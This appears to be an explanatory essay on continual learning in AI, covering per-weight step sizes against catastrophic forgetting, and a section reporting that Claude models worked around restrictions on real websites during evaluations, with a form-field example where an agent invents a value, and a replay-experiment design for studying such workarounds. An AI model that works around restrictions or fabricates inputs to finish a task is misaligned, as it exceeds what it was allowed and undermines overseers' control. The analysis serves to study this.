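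The difficulty is that changing the weights after a single experience tends to damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". Ordinary training moves every weight by its gradient gᵢ multiplied by the same step size α. He proposes a separate step size for each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ gᵢ

Suppose one weight matters for spelling in general and another only for one customer's invoices, and an unusual invoice gives both a gradient of 2. With a shared step size of 0.1, both weights move by 0.2, and the model's spelling may suffer. With step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1, the first moves by only 0.002 while the second still moves by 0.2. In a real network, no single weight has such a clear role, so the system has to learn the step sizes. Learning them is a form of meta-learning, with the step sizes taking the place of the starting point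 that MAML learns.

The second part of the proposal is to keep adding new units with random weights and let training strengthen the useful ones. Javed says developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. The methods are still a research plan, and Sutton hopes to have them working together within a couple of years.

The results on unfamiliar games support the reply that memory and context may be enough, at least for some jobs. GPT-6 Astra did far better at them once the harness preserved its reasoning, with no change to its weights. But a game lasts hours, and its rules are easy to put into words. The robot trials give Sutton and Javed more support. Apptronik's humanoid needed a few weeks of extra training to do well on the production line, and a grip or a movement may be hard to record in a form a model can use later. Notes therefore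 seem likely to be most useful in office work, where an agent mostly needs to remember facts and procedures.

Learning on the job also requires a way to tell whether an action was right. Sutton made this point in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that language models have no such signal during normal interaction. His own agents would also need this signal, and much office work doesn't provide it.

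Continual learning would also make supervision harder. If the weights of every copy kept changing, the model in use would no longer be the one its developers tested.

### When agents work around a restriction

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

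An agent that finds another route when the first is blocked is adapting, and in these cases it does so on sites that weren't built as tests. As in OpenAI's hacking test, the agent usually does this to finish its assigned task rather than to pursue a new goal. The cases don't show how often this happens, because a list of incidents leaves out the times a model stopped instead.

These observations show that the freedom an agent is formally given can differ from the freedom it takes. In its response, Anthropic also withdrew permission from capable models. Predictions that competition will steadily increase the permission given to models don't account for such withdrawals. The decision was easier than most because the company could suspend access for its own evaluations without taking a product away from its customers.

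When an agent works around an obstacle, observers can't tell from the incident alone which ability made the workaround possible. Suppose an online form rejects an agent's entry because a required field is empty, and the agent fills the field with an invented value. The log would show the same value whether the agent was repeating a habit from thousands of such forms in training, had tried twice and learned from the error messages what the form would accept, or had noticed the field's red border in a screenshot. In all these cases, reinforcement learning may have taught the agent to keep going, because training rewarded finished tasks.

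To separate these explanations, researchers could copy the website and replay the episode many times from just before the restriction appeared. In some runs they would delete the record of the earlier failed attempts, in others they would replace the screenshots with text containing the same information, and in others they would do both. If the workaround disappeared only when the failed attempts were missing, the agent had probably learned it during the job. If it appeared in every version, the agent needed neither the failed attempts nor the screenshots, and the workaround more likely came from something the model had learned in training.
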